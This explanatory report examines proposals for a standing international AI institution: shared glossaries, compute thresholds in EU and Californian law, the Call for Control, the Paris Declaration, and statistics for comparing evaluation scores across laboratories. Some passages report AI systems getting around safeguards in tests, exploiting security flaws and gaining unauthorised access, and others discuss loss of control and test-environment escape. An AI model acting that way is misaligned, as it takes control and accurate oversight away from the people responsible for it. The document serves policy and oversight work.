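# A standing international institution for AI: common terms, measurement, transparency and safety testing

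## What would a standing international AI body be, and who has asked for one?

A standing international institution for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a permanent organisation through which states agree how to describe, test and report on the most advanced AI systems. No such organisation existed at the start of December 2026. Standards committees, a network of government testing institutes and several parts of the United Nations (UN) each do part of this work. Governments have also met at a series of AI summits since 2023.

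Twenty-two leaders asked UN members on 21 September 2026 to explore creating an international institution for AI (*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, website of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Seven weeks later, a group of states and companies signed a declaration in Paris on common methods of evaluation, and on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a multilateral framework within a year. Some of the people behind these requests want an office that sets technical standards, while others want a body that could also check what companies do.

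### The parts of a standing institution

A standing institution has a mandate, members, a secretariat, a budget and procedures. The mandate is a written statement of what the body may do, and it lasts for years or indefinitely. The members, usually states, make the decisions. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who draft texts, keep records and continue the work between meetings. The budget pays for that staff and comes mostly from members' contributions. The procedures set out who may submit a draft, how long others have to comment, whether adoption requires a vote or consensus, and how a new text replaces an old one.

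The procedures may matter most for AI because the subject changes so quickly. For example, members might agree that a model counts as advanced if its training used more than a certain amount of computing, and developers might then reach the same ability with much less. A standing body's secretariat can propose a new definition, collect comments, put it to the members and publish a dated second edition. Without such a body, the old definition stays in use until enough governments take an interest in changing it at the same time.

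A summit depends heavily on its host. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, traces the history of the AI summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, had clear aims: firmer science on the risks of advanced AI, a venue where companies could present their safety frameworks (their published statements of which risks they test for and how they respond), and cooperation on risks that cross borders. It led to a panel of scientists and an International AI Safety Report. The Seoul meeting of May 2024 kept the same aims. France then won the right to host the next full summit and renamed it the AI Action Summit, a change RUSI called unexpected. A fixed mandate would have made that change harder, though members can also rewrite a mandate or withhold money from a secretariat. A permanent organisation's staff and budget can also keep it going after it has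 stopped being useful.

A declaration is a text in which governments or companies announce what they intend to do. Britain and Norway signed a typical one on 12 November 2026, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their ministers undertook to explore cooperation in six areas, including an exchange of testing practice between the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and AI Norway, the two countries' AI bodies. Under its closing paragraph, the statement creates no rights or obligations in international or domestic law, and the cooperation depends on available resources. Such a text can help two offices start working together, but it provides no staff to make sure the work gets done.

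In a loose network, organisations cooperate while each keeps its own staff, money and legal powers. The main example in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (hereafter the Network), whose members work on common testing methods. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Such a network can do good technical work, but its results are not binding, and a member that loses interest can stop taking part.

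### Four functions, and what lies outside them

The work that governments have asked for falls into four functions, and each would have a concrete product.

- **Agreeing terms** would produce a glossary, with numbered definitions that laws, contracts and test reports could cite. The word "deployment" shows the need for one. If one country counts a company's internal use of a model as deployment and another counts only public release, a duty to test "before deployment" falls due at different times in the two places.
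- **Making measurements comparable** would produce a reference test: a fixed set of tasks, with fixed rules on tools, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring. Several laboratories would run it on the same model. Where their scores differ, they can look for the cause in their own methods before they draw conclusions about anyone's model.
- **Setting transparency and reporting standards** would produce a reporting template. A developer would fill in the same fields for every authority: which model, which risks, who tested it and when, how, with what result, and what the developer has held back.
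- **Coordinating what countries expect of safety testing** would produce a testing minimum. This is a floor for what developers or evaluators test, at what stage, and with how much access to the model. National authorities could then make it binding under their own laws.

These four products depend on each other. For example, a minimum that requires developers to test frontier models for cyberattack ability before deployment needs definitions of at least "frontier model" and "deployment". An authority that receives a score from a foreign laboratory needs a reason to trust it, and a reference test can supply one. Unless reports follow one template, officials will struggle to tell whether two developers tested for the same thing. A body could still start on all four at once, and a template needs less scientific agreement than a reference test does.

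Some proposals go further and add licensing, inspection or control of computing power. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Inspection means that outside officials examine sites, records or systems to check whether a developer follows the rules. Control of computing power means tracking or limiting the chips and data centres used to train large models.

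An open letter of July 2026 on slowing AI development offers some support for such a body. Fortune (2026) reported that its signatories wanted tools that can verify that a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules at once. The magazine added that some experts have suggested a deal similar to nuclear arms control. According to Gizmodo, an earlier appeal for international "red lines" on AI called for a list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee the agreement.

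The two sorts of proposal differ mostly in what a state gives up. A government gives up little by adopting a glossary, but admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre exposes commercial and perhaps military secrets, and in practice would need a treaty. The proposals are still connected, because an inspector needs a definition and a test to find that a company has broken a rule. A body that began with the four functions would therefore be doing work that a stricter regime also needs. States might never take that further step, though, and a government that wanted to avoid firm limits could use the body's work as a reason to wait.

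### Basic vocabulary

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The models that qualify change as technology advances, and legal definitions differ on which ones to include.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. These can differ widely for one model, which may be able to write working attack code but rarely do so unprompted and refuse when a user asks. Results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence of what a determined user could achieve.

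A *technical standard* is a document in which a recognised body sets out terms, methods or requirements. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. *Conformity assessment* is the check, often by a third party, that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. For example, a standard might specify how to count successes in a test of hacking skill. A laboratory would carry out an evaluation by running that test on a model, and an assessor would check that the laboratory had followed the standard.

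A *national AI institute* is a state body that evaluates advanced AI, such as UK AISI or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. The Brussels think tank CFG, in recommendations for the 2025 Paris summit, also counted Singapore and France among the countries with such an institute or something similar. The European Union's AI Office also enforces the rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act. If these offices were members of an international body, some could therefore make an agreed text legally binding, while others could only recommend it.

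### Who does part of the job now

| Body | What it does now | Nearest function |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | National AI institutes and similar bodies compare evaluation methods and test models together | Comparable measurement |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Publishes a definition of an AI system that lawmakers have borrowed, and hosts a voluntary reporting framework for developers | Terms; reporting |
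| International Organization for Standardization and International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) | A joint committee writes voluntary AI standards, including a vocabulary | Terms; test methods |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | This UN agency sets telecommunications standards and brings governments and industry together on AI standards | Technical standards |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Independent experts assess the evidence on AI | Shared evidence for all four |
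| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and others meet to discuss AI policy | A forum for all four |

None of these bodies has the job of setting a minimum standard of testing for frontier models, and the links between them are voluntary. For example, the people who write an OECD reporting form can choose whether to use an ISO/IEC definition. One could also use the table to argue against a new organisation, since states could widen the mandates of existing bodies and avoid the expense of another secretariat. The leaders who signed the Call for Control left both options open.

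### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the Call on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. They and their co-signatories gave as a reason for acting that capable AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests, exploited security flaws and gained access to real systems without permission.

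They made demands of three groups. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and call governments together when a model passes a capability threshold.

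The word "explore" does not commit anyone to creating anything. "Mandatory" appears in the demand to companies, but a company cannot bind its competitors, so in practice the duty would have to come from national law. "Enable verification" could mean helping one country's institute confirm another's test results, which falls within the four functions, or it could mean inspection. It is unclear from the text which is meant.

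The power to convene states would be new. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards, reporting or consultation become due. Before the institution could call states together, its members would have to agree on one, someone would have to test the model and find that it had crossed the threshold, and the other governments would have to believe the result. These steps depend on terms, measurements and reports that states do not yet share. Governments had already taken up the first step. As CFG noted, they recognised in a ministerial statement at Seoul in 2024 that they had a part to play in identifying thresholds of risk.

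Press accounts made the Call sound firmer than it is. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described the Call as seeking binding international government oversight, which goes further than its request to explore an institution. In the Wall Street Journal, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) compared the wider push by Western leaders to the early nuclear arms treaties. It also reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada had proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Carney's proposal may be more ambitious than the Call he signed, but the article gives little detail.

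The signatories at the launch came from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's announcement of the same day, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives a total of 22 leaders from 20 countries.

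A day later the Dutch government published the text, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The list was still open, so small differences between counts are to be expected. The absences Stanciuc recorded at that point matter more: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Britain had its own plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

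### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the next round on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. By Macron's count, about 50 people took part in Paris or by video, including heads of government, researchers and the heads of large AI companies. The meeting produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Its signatories cited the Call for Control as part of the groundwork and made three commitments of their own.

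One aim is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, based on common technical standards and test methods. The signatories named in particular the loss of human control over AI systems and misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recognised that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository, which might hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results.

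Under another commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, and promised independent third-party evaluation. Developers undertook to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Their promise to support outside evaluators is weaker, applying only "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

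The remaining commitment is to share information and set up early warning. The signatories saw value in aligning how they classify incidents and in promptly reporting serious ones to each other. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories were cautious about anything more permanent and saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

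The declaration's signatories did not ask for a standing institution, but much of what they promised is work that one would do. Someone has to choose the standardised format, host the repository, decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, and follow up with signatories who send nothing. The declaration has no budget or deadline, and the signatories assigned none of these tasks to a named office.

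A secretariat could keep a single official text, and the early official copies of the Paris Call already differ. The host's version, on the Élysée's site, is titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch page has "Declaration" in its title. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the word is missing from the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

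The lists of names differ too. The Canadian page lists six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories, among them LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch page, from 10 November, lists nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but does not list the Japanese company Sakana AI or the civil society groups. The lists may differ only because the text was still open for signature. Such differences would matter more in a glossary or a minimum testing standard, where one word can decide whether a duty applies.

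The states on the Dutch list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta and China did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign either.

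Only five states are on both the Call's launch list and the Dutch list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Singapore, Australia and twelve other countries had backed the idea of exploring an institution but were not on the Paris list by 10 November. France, Japan and Britain, three of the large countries absent in September, did sign the Paris text, which asks for less in the way of a new body. Of the six governments that Stanciuc had named as missing from the Call, the United States, China and India were still on neither list.

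The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed to the absence of shared risk limits. In the text, developers promise to have a means of shutting a model down, but no test result or level of ability would oblige them to use it. A standing body with only the four functions would not fix this by itself, but it could give governments a common way to specify such a limit and to tell when a model has reached it.

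### Proposals at the United Nations

Singapore made the most specific suggestion about form. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the detailed rules to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention does. This lets states create a permanent forum before they agree on hard limits, but the later agreements may be weak or never be reached.

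Balakrishnan also said that the world may need an institution to perform for AI some of the functions of bodies that set common technical standards. Garekar reported that the minister's examples were the ITU, which looks after global telecommunications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works to keep nuclear technology safe and in peaceful use. Companies have a commercial reason to follow ITU standards, because equipment that doesn't meet them may not connect with other companies' equipment. The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but it sends inspectors to nuclear sites as well. Since Balakrishnan spoke of technical standards and of only "some" functions, the speech fits a body that sets standards better than one that also inspects, though it does not exclude inspection.

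In the same speech, Balakrishnan said it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. The minister instead asked for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Balakrishnan compared these safeguards to traffic lights, which drivers understand in the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore, and added that a durable arrangement must give every state a real stake, including those without advanced models or much money. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a common international legal framework for AI in a speech at the same Assembly.

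At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres asked member states to draw up, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI. He said it should be "globally inclusive and principles-based" and have independent, credible oversight. As a starting point, he suggested shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for that oversight, according to the AFP report in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The proposal is close to the fourth function, the testing minimum, but leaves open whether a new organisation, an existing one or national authorities would provide the oversight.

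AFP's reporter thought international regulation was "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That judgement applies more to binding rules than to a glossary or a reporting template, but the timetable is tight even for a glossary or template. Guterres's term was nearly over, and member states had yet to choose the successor who would take office in the new year and inherit the deadline.

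## How could countries agree on what AI terms mean?

Some of the terms that an international glossary would need to define already have conflicting legal definitions. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced models, both identify the most powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them, but they set different thresholds.

### One model under two laws

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total is a rough measure of the scale of the training.

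The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026. The example model used five times that amount. *General-Purpose AI Model Governance*, an online guide, lists the extra duties for this class. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against cyberattack. A developer can contest the presumption if it can show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

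The same model is at half of California's threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with no larger model is not a "frontier developer", so SB 53 does not require it to publish or report anything. If the model had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, its developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer also had yearly revenue above $500 million, it would have to publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), New York also uses 10²⁶.

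The two laws differ in more than their computing thresholds. The EU treats computing only as evidence of what a model can do. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. California uses computing as its only test. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the EU text mentions only floating-point operations.

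SB 53 also has two inconsistent definitions of "catastrophic risk". The main part covers only risks from frontier models, while the part on whistleblowers covers risks from any foundation model. If a company also has a larger model, its employees could therefore have legal protection when they warn about the 5 × 10²⁵ model, even though the company doesn't have to report on it to the state.

An international body could not make either legislature change its number, and the numbers may differ for good reasons. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the body could give both places a shared name for the models they have in mind, and publish a table showing which law covers which models.

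### Three definitions of "AI system"

Countries have come closer to agreement on the broader term "AI system". The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 and amended it in 2024, according to *Examples of international activities* (2026), a list by OIML, the international body for legal metrology. OECD members revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU used nearly the same words in the AI Act. A third definition is in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022).

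| Element | OECD (2023) | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 22989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Engineered system |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Defined by humans |
| Method | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same as OECD | Not in the definition |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same as OECD | Forecasts, content, recommendations, decisions |
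| Effect | Can influence physical or virtual environments | Same as OECD | Not in the definition |
| Autonomy | Varies between systems (second sentence) | Varying levels, in the main sentence | Levels of automation, in a note |
| Change after deployment | Varies between systems (second sentence) | Possible but not required | Not in the definition |

All three definitions cover a chatbot, a film recommender and a program that screens loan applications. They differ on simpler software, such as a program that forecasts a firm's cash flow from a formula its accountants wrote. This program arguably fits the ISO/IEC wording because it is an engineered system that produces forecasts for a human purpose, although the notes around that definition suggest the committee had AI techniques in mind. It should fall outside the other two definitions because it doesn't infer anything.

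Such cases have legal consequences in Europe because the Act covers only systems that meet the definition, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) point out. *AI know it when AI see it*, by the law firm Linklaters, observed that the guidelines give no exhaustive list but offer some assurance that many traditional computing systems are excluded.

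The difference in wording about objectives matters more for advanced models, because a language model picks up tendencies in training that nobody wrote down. "Explicit or implicit" covers these tendencies, while "defined by humans" is a poor fit if the concern is a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it.

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention also adopted the OECD wording almost unchanged. California legislators used most of it in SB 53, but to define "artificial intelligence model", and they combined the ISO/IEC and OECD phrases as "engineered or machine-based". Timing probably helped the OECD, because its governments settled the text just as EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act. The US Congress had already put the OECD's 2019 wording into a federal statute in 2020. That older version refers to human-defined objectives and does not list content among the outputs, and the OECD's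 later revision did not change the statute.

ISO/IEC 22989 has instead spread through national standards bodies, which adopt it as their own. The standard's catalogue entry (ISO, 2022) lists identical versions in Japan, Australia, Brazil and India, among others. These national versions are voluntary, so they shape contracts and technical documents more than statutes.

### How a body would build a glossary

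The first step is to collect existing definitions from statutes, standards, company frameworks and regulators' guidance. Some offices have already sorted part of this material. For example, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists terms from the AI Act by article number in its *Definitions*.

The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reported that ISO, IEEE, the OECD, the ITU itself and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) all have rich vocabularies for risk, control and evidence, but that these only partly overlap. Translating between them is slow and error-prone, which makes test results hard to compare across borders. The ITU proposed mapping the existing terms into a single open glossary and inviting standards bodies to check and refine the mapping. It gave no count of how many terms match, so its finding is best read as the experience of people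 who work with these documents, although the two laws above support it.

The mapping is a crosswalk, a table that matches the terms of one text to those of another. Each row should record how good the match is, because a bare list of equivalents hides the problem. A few rows for the EU and California would look like this:

| Idea | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced models | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier model | California's term is narrower |
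| Company that makes the model | Provider | Frontier developer | Partial: California's term applies once training starts, the EU's when the model goes to market |
| Release | Placing on the market | Deploy | Partial: California leaves out access given mainly for development or evaluation |
| Organisation that uses the system | Deployer | No term | False match: in California, it is the developer that deploys |

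A crosswalk is meant to catch errors like the one in the last row. A Californian lawyer reading "deployer" in a European contract could easily take it to mean the company that built the model.

NIST has made several crosswalks for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. It worked with Singapore in 2023 to match the framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, and with Japan in 2024 on a crosswalk that began with terminology. These help a company that has followed one text see how much of the other it has covered. But most crosswalks match only two texts. The best argument for the ITU's proposal is that ten vocabularies need 45 crosswalks if each is matched to every other, but only ten if each is matched to one central glossary.

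The EU and the United States went further by publishing a joint list of 65 AI terms in 2023 through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides. They published a second edition in April 2024, at the council's last meeting before the change of administration in Washington. The list's future depends on whether the council continues.

Next, the drafters would test each candidate definition on awkward cases. They would find, for example, that two existing definitions of "frontier model" can classify the same model differently. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reports that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at Seoul in 2024, apply the term to highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. On a strict reading, only the leader qualifies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts any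 general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If today's best model scores 80 on an agreed set of tests and the best of those older models scores 60, a new model scoring 65 meets the Forum's definition but not the strict reading of Seoul's.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes the Forum's wording and proposes a similar definition, which covers models and systems whose results across a wide range of general tests are at most a year behind the best available. Because it includes systems, an ordinary model with powerful tools around it could qualify. A specialised model for designing proteins would probably not meet either definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, includes models at the frontier of specialised domains, so the protein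 model could meet its definition. Members would then have concrete disagreements to settle about whether to include specialised models, whether to include systems, and how far behind the leader a model may be.

The agreed text then needs an edition number and a date. ISO and IEC revise their vocabulary by numbered amendments. The draft of the first, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), adds terms that the 2022 edition lacked, including "AI model" and "generative AI system". A second amendment joined the work programme in October 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) page for *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/AWI Amd 2*. The first amendment defines "generative AI" as a field of research and development and uses "generative AI system" for the software, so a law that copied the shorter term would, as written, regulate a research field.

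Finally, the body has to retire old definitions. It can mark an edition as withdrawn, name its replacement and set a changeover date, but it has to keep the old text available because laws and contracts may still cite it. Lawmakers can cite a dated edition, but unless someone amends the statute, it will fall behind, as happened in the United States with the OECD's 2019 wording. They can instead cite whichever edition is current, but that in effect lets foreign officials change domestic law. Many parliaments would find that unacceptable for a term that triggers penalties, though perhaps not for one that only affects how people fill in a form.

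### Terms that carry a policy choice

Better drafting can solve the problem with "deploy", but not with terms whose meaning depends on how much risk a government will accept or whom it wants to regulate.

**Loss of control.** Under SB 53, loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury is a critical safety incident, but the law doesn't define the phrase. The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy described it as models operating in harmful ways without a human overseer's direct control, according to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Neither text makes clear whether the model has to resist its operators or whether it is enough that nobody was watching. An escape from a test environment that injures nobody may be a valuable warning, but it falls outside SB 53's loss-of-control item. A glossary could separate the event from its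 consequences, for example by defining loss of control as a state in which the operator can't stop or correct a system. Each government could then decide which consequences make it reportable.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Two countries can accept that definition and measure the same risk but still disagree on whether a model is safe, because one may tolerate more risk. The ITU described how countries' different risk thresholds can affect joint testing, citing work by Japan and the UK on guardrails in languages other than English. ISO and IEC faced this problem long ago with ordinary products. Their guide for committees defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk and advises against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective. An AI glossary could do the same and ask authors to name the requirement a model has met.

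Qiao and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. The distinction between open-weight and open-source matters when a legal exemption depends on it. The AI Act spares some open-source models part of the usual paperwork if they don't carry systemic risk, and its conditions include a licence that allows use, modification and redistribution. A model that anyone can download but may not use commercially is open-weight but fails that condition. The glossary can keep the two terms separate, but legislators should decide whether openness deserves lighter treatment.

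The definition of recursive self-improvement may soon determine what a state can forbid. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a scenario where a model can design its own successor without human input. Eight days earlier Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used the term for the point at which AI fully automates AI research and development. The first definition concerns a single model and its successor, and the second concerns an entire research process. Both are so extreme that a company whose models do nearly all the work while one employee approves each training run would fall outside both, though that is roughly the company a regulator would want to know about. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line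 on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. A shared scale, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without human help, might work better than a single definition. Governments could agree on the scale and choose different points on it.

### Would a shared definition soon be out of date?

One objection is that an international definition would preserve whatever its drafters could agree on at the time, including their mistakes. Training compute thresholds are the obvious example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and tenfold is the difference between the European and Californian thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far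 from the frontier.

It can also miss models that are. Developers now get much of a model's ability from extra computing while it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to this computing. The paper also reports other ways to stay below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. California partly closes the gap by counting later fine-tuning towards the total. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

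The political half of the objection also has support. The California Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) records that the bill's authors raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold, among other changes to address opponents' concerns. An international glossary that copied these numbers would spread one legislature's compromise to countries that had no part in it.

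The usual answer is to define the term by function and number each edition. Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI functionally, by capability. They set no compute threshold and expect the boundary to move. The Seoul commitments and the EU's "high-impact capabilities" take much the same approach, so a functional definition already has support from Chinese and European experts, companies and EU lawmakers.

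A functional definition is harder to use, however, because a developer can't measure a model's capabilities before training it, and two laboratories may disagree about them afterwards. Compute is known early and is easy to count. *Beyond Training* still describes it as a useful first screen, and the Institute for Law & AI argued in a commentary that numerical thresholds help keep rules proportionate and narrow, provided someone updates them.

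The most workable approach seems to be for the glossary to define a frontier model by what it can do, and for a dated annex to give a compute figure as a sign that a model probably qualifies. The AI Act already has this structure, with a presumption that developers can rebut and a duty on the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10²⁵ as the Act's initial threshold, and the figure was unchanged in the text of July 2026. Because a power to update may go unused, an international body would do better to give each figure an expiry date, after which members must renew or replace it.

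California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update "frontier model" and two related terms, but it can't change them itself. Legislators chose this approach after dropping a plan to let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether outsiders can verify it, and what thresholds international standards use. An agreed international definition could therefore enter Californian law if the department recommended it and the legislature followed that advice.

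## How could test results from different countries be made comparable?

A definition of "frontier model" based on ability is useful only if laboratories that test the same model get similar results. Their results can differ widely even when nobody makes a mistake, because a score depends on how a laboratory runs the test as well as on the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", November 2026). The 100% is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable software around it, while the 70.3% is fairer for ranking it against other companies' models. If a country set a capability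 threshold at 90% without specifying the setup, nobody could tell whether Astra had crossed it.

### What two laboratories have to fix

| Setting | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | Developers update models, and hosting companies may run the same one with a shorter memory or less precise arithmetic |
| Prompts | One model may misread an instruction that another follows |
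| Tools | A model that can run code may solve tasks it would otherwise fail |
| Computing budget | More reasoning per task generally raises the score |
| Elicitation | A team that works on the setup for weeks may find ability that the default settings hide |
| Safeguards | A model that refuses a dangerous task gets no credit for being able to do it |
| Scoring | Graders may treat a partly correct answer differently |
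| Number of runs | Answers vary from one run to the next |

The Network (NAAIMES) published guidance on these settings, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It recommends that laboratories always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they want to compare results. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. To find out what a model can do, they may have to adapt the prompt to it, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's ability.

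An international body could ask for both kinds of result. In a fixed round, every laboratory would use the same prompts, tools and budget, as in the reference test described earlier. In an open round, laboratories would have the same budget but could adapt the setup, and the highest score achieved honestly would be the best evidence so far of what the model can do. Astra's two scores roughly correspond to these rounds.

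The scoring rule can matter as much as the setup. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt. A laboratory that reports the average success rate per attempt will get about 30%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds will get about 97%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The ten-attempt rule suits a risk such as hacking, where an attacker can often try again, while the per-attempt average suits a task where a single error does harm.

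A model's answers may vary even when testers set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. One possible cause is the way the host batches requests. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to run each task several times. They should also keep full logs and record the model version, host, code version and settings, so that another laboratory can repeat the work.

### How much of a gap is due to chance?

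Two laboratories with identical settings will rarely get exactly the same score. The standard error of a score estimates how far it would typically move if the laboratory drew a new set of similar tasks. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose laboratory A scores a model at 60% on 200 tasks, and laboratory B scores it at 68% on another 200 tasks from the same pool. Their standard errors are

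- A: √(0.60 × 0.40/200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points
- B: √(0.68 × 0.32/200) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

The standard error of the 8-point gap is √(3.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points, so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors. If the two laboratories differed only in their choice of tasks, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

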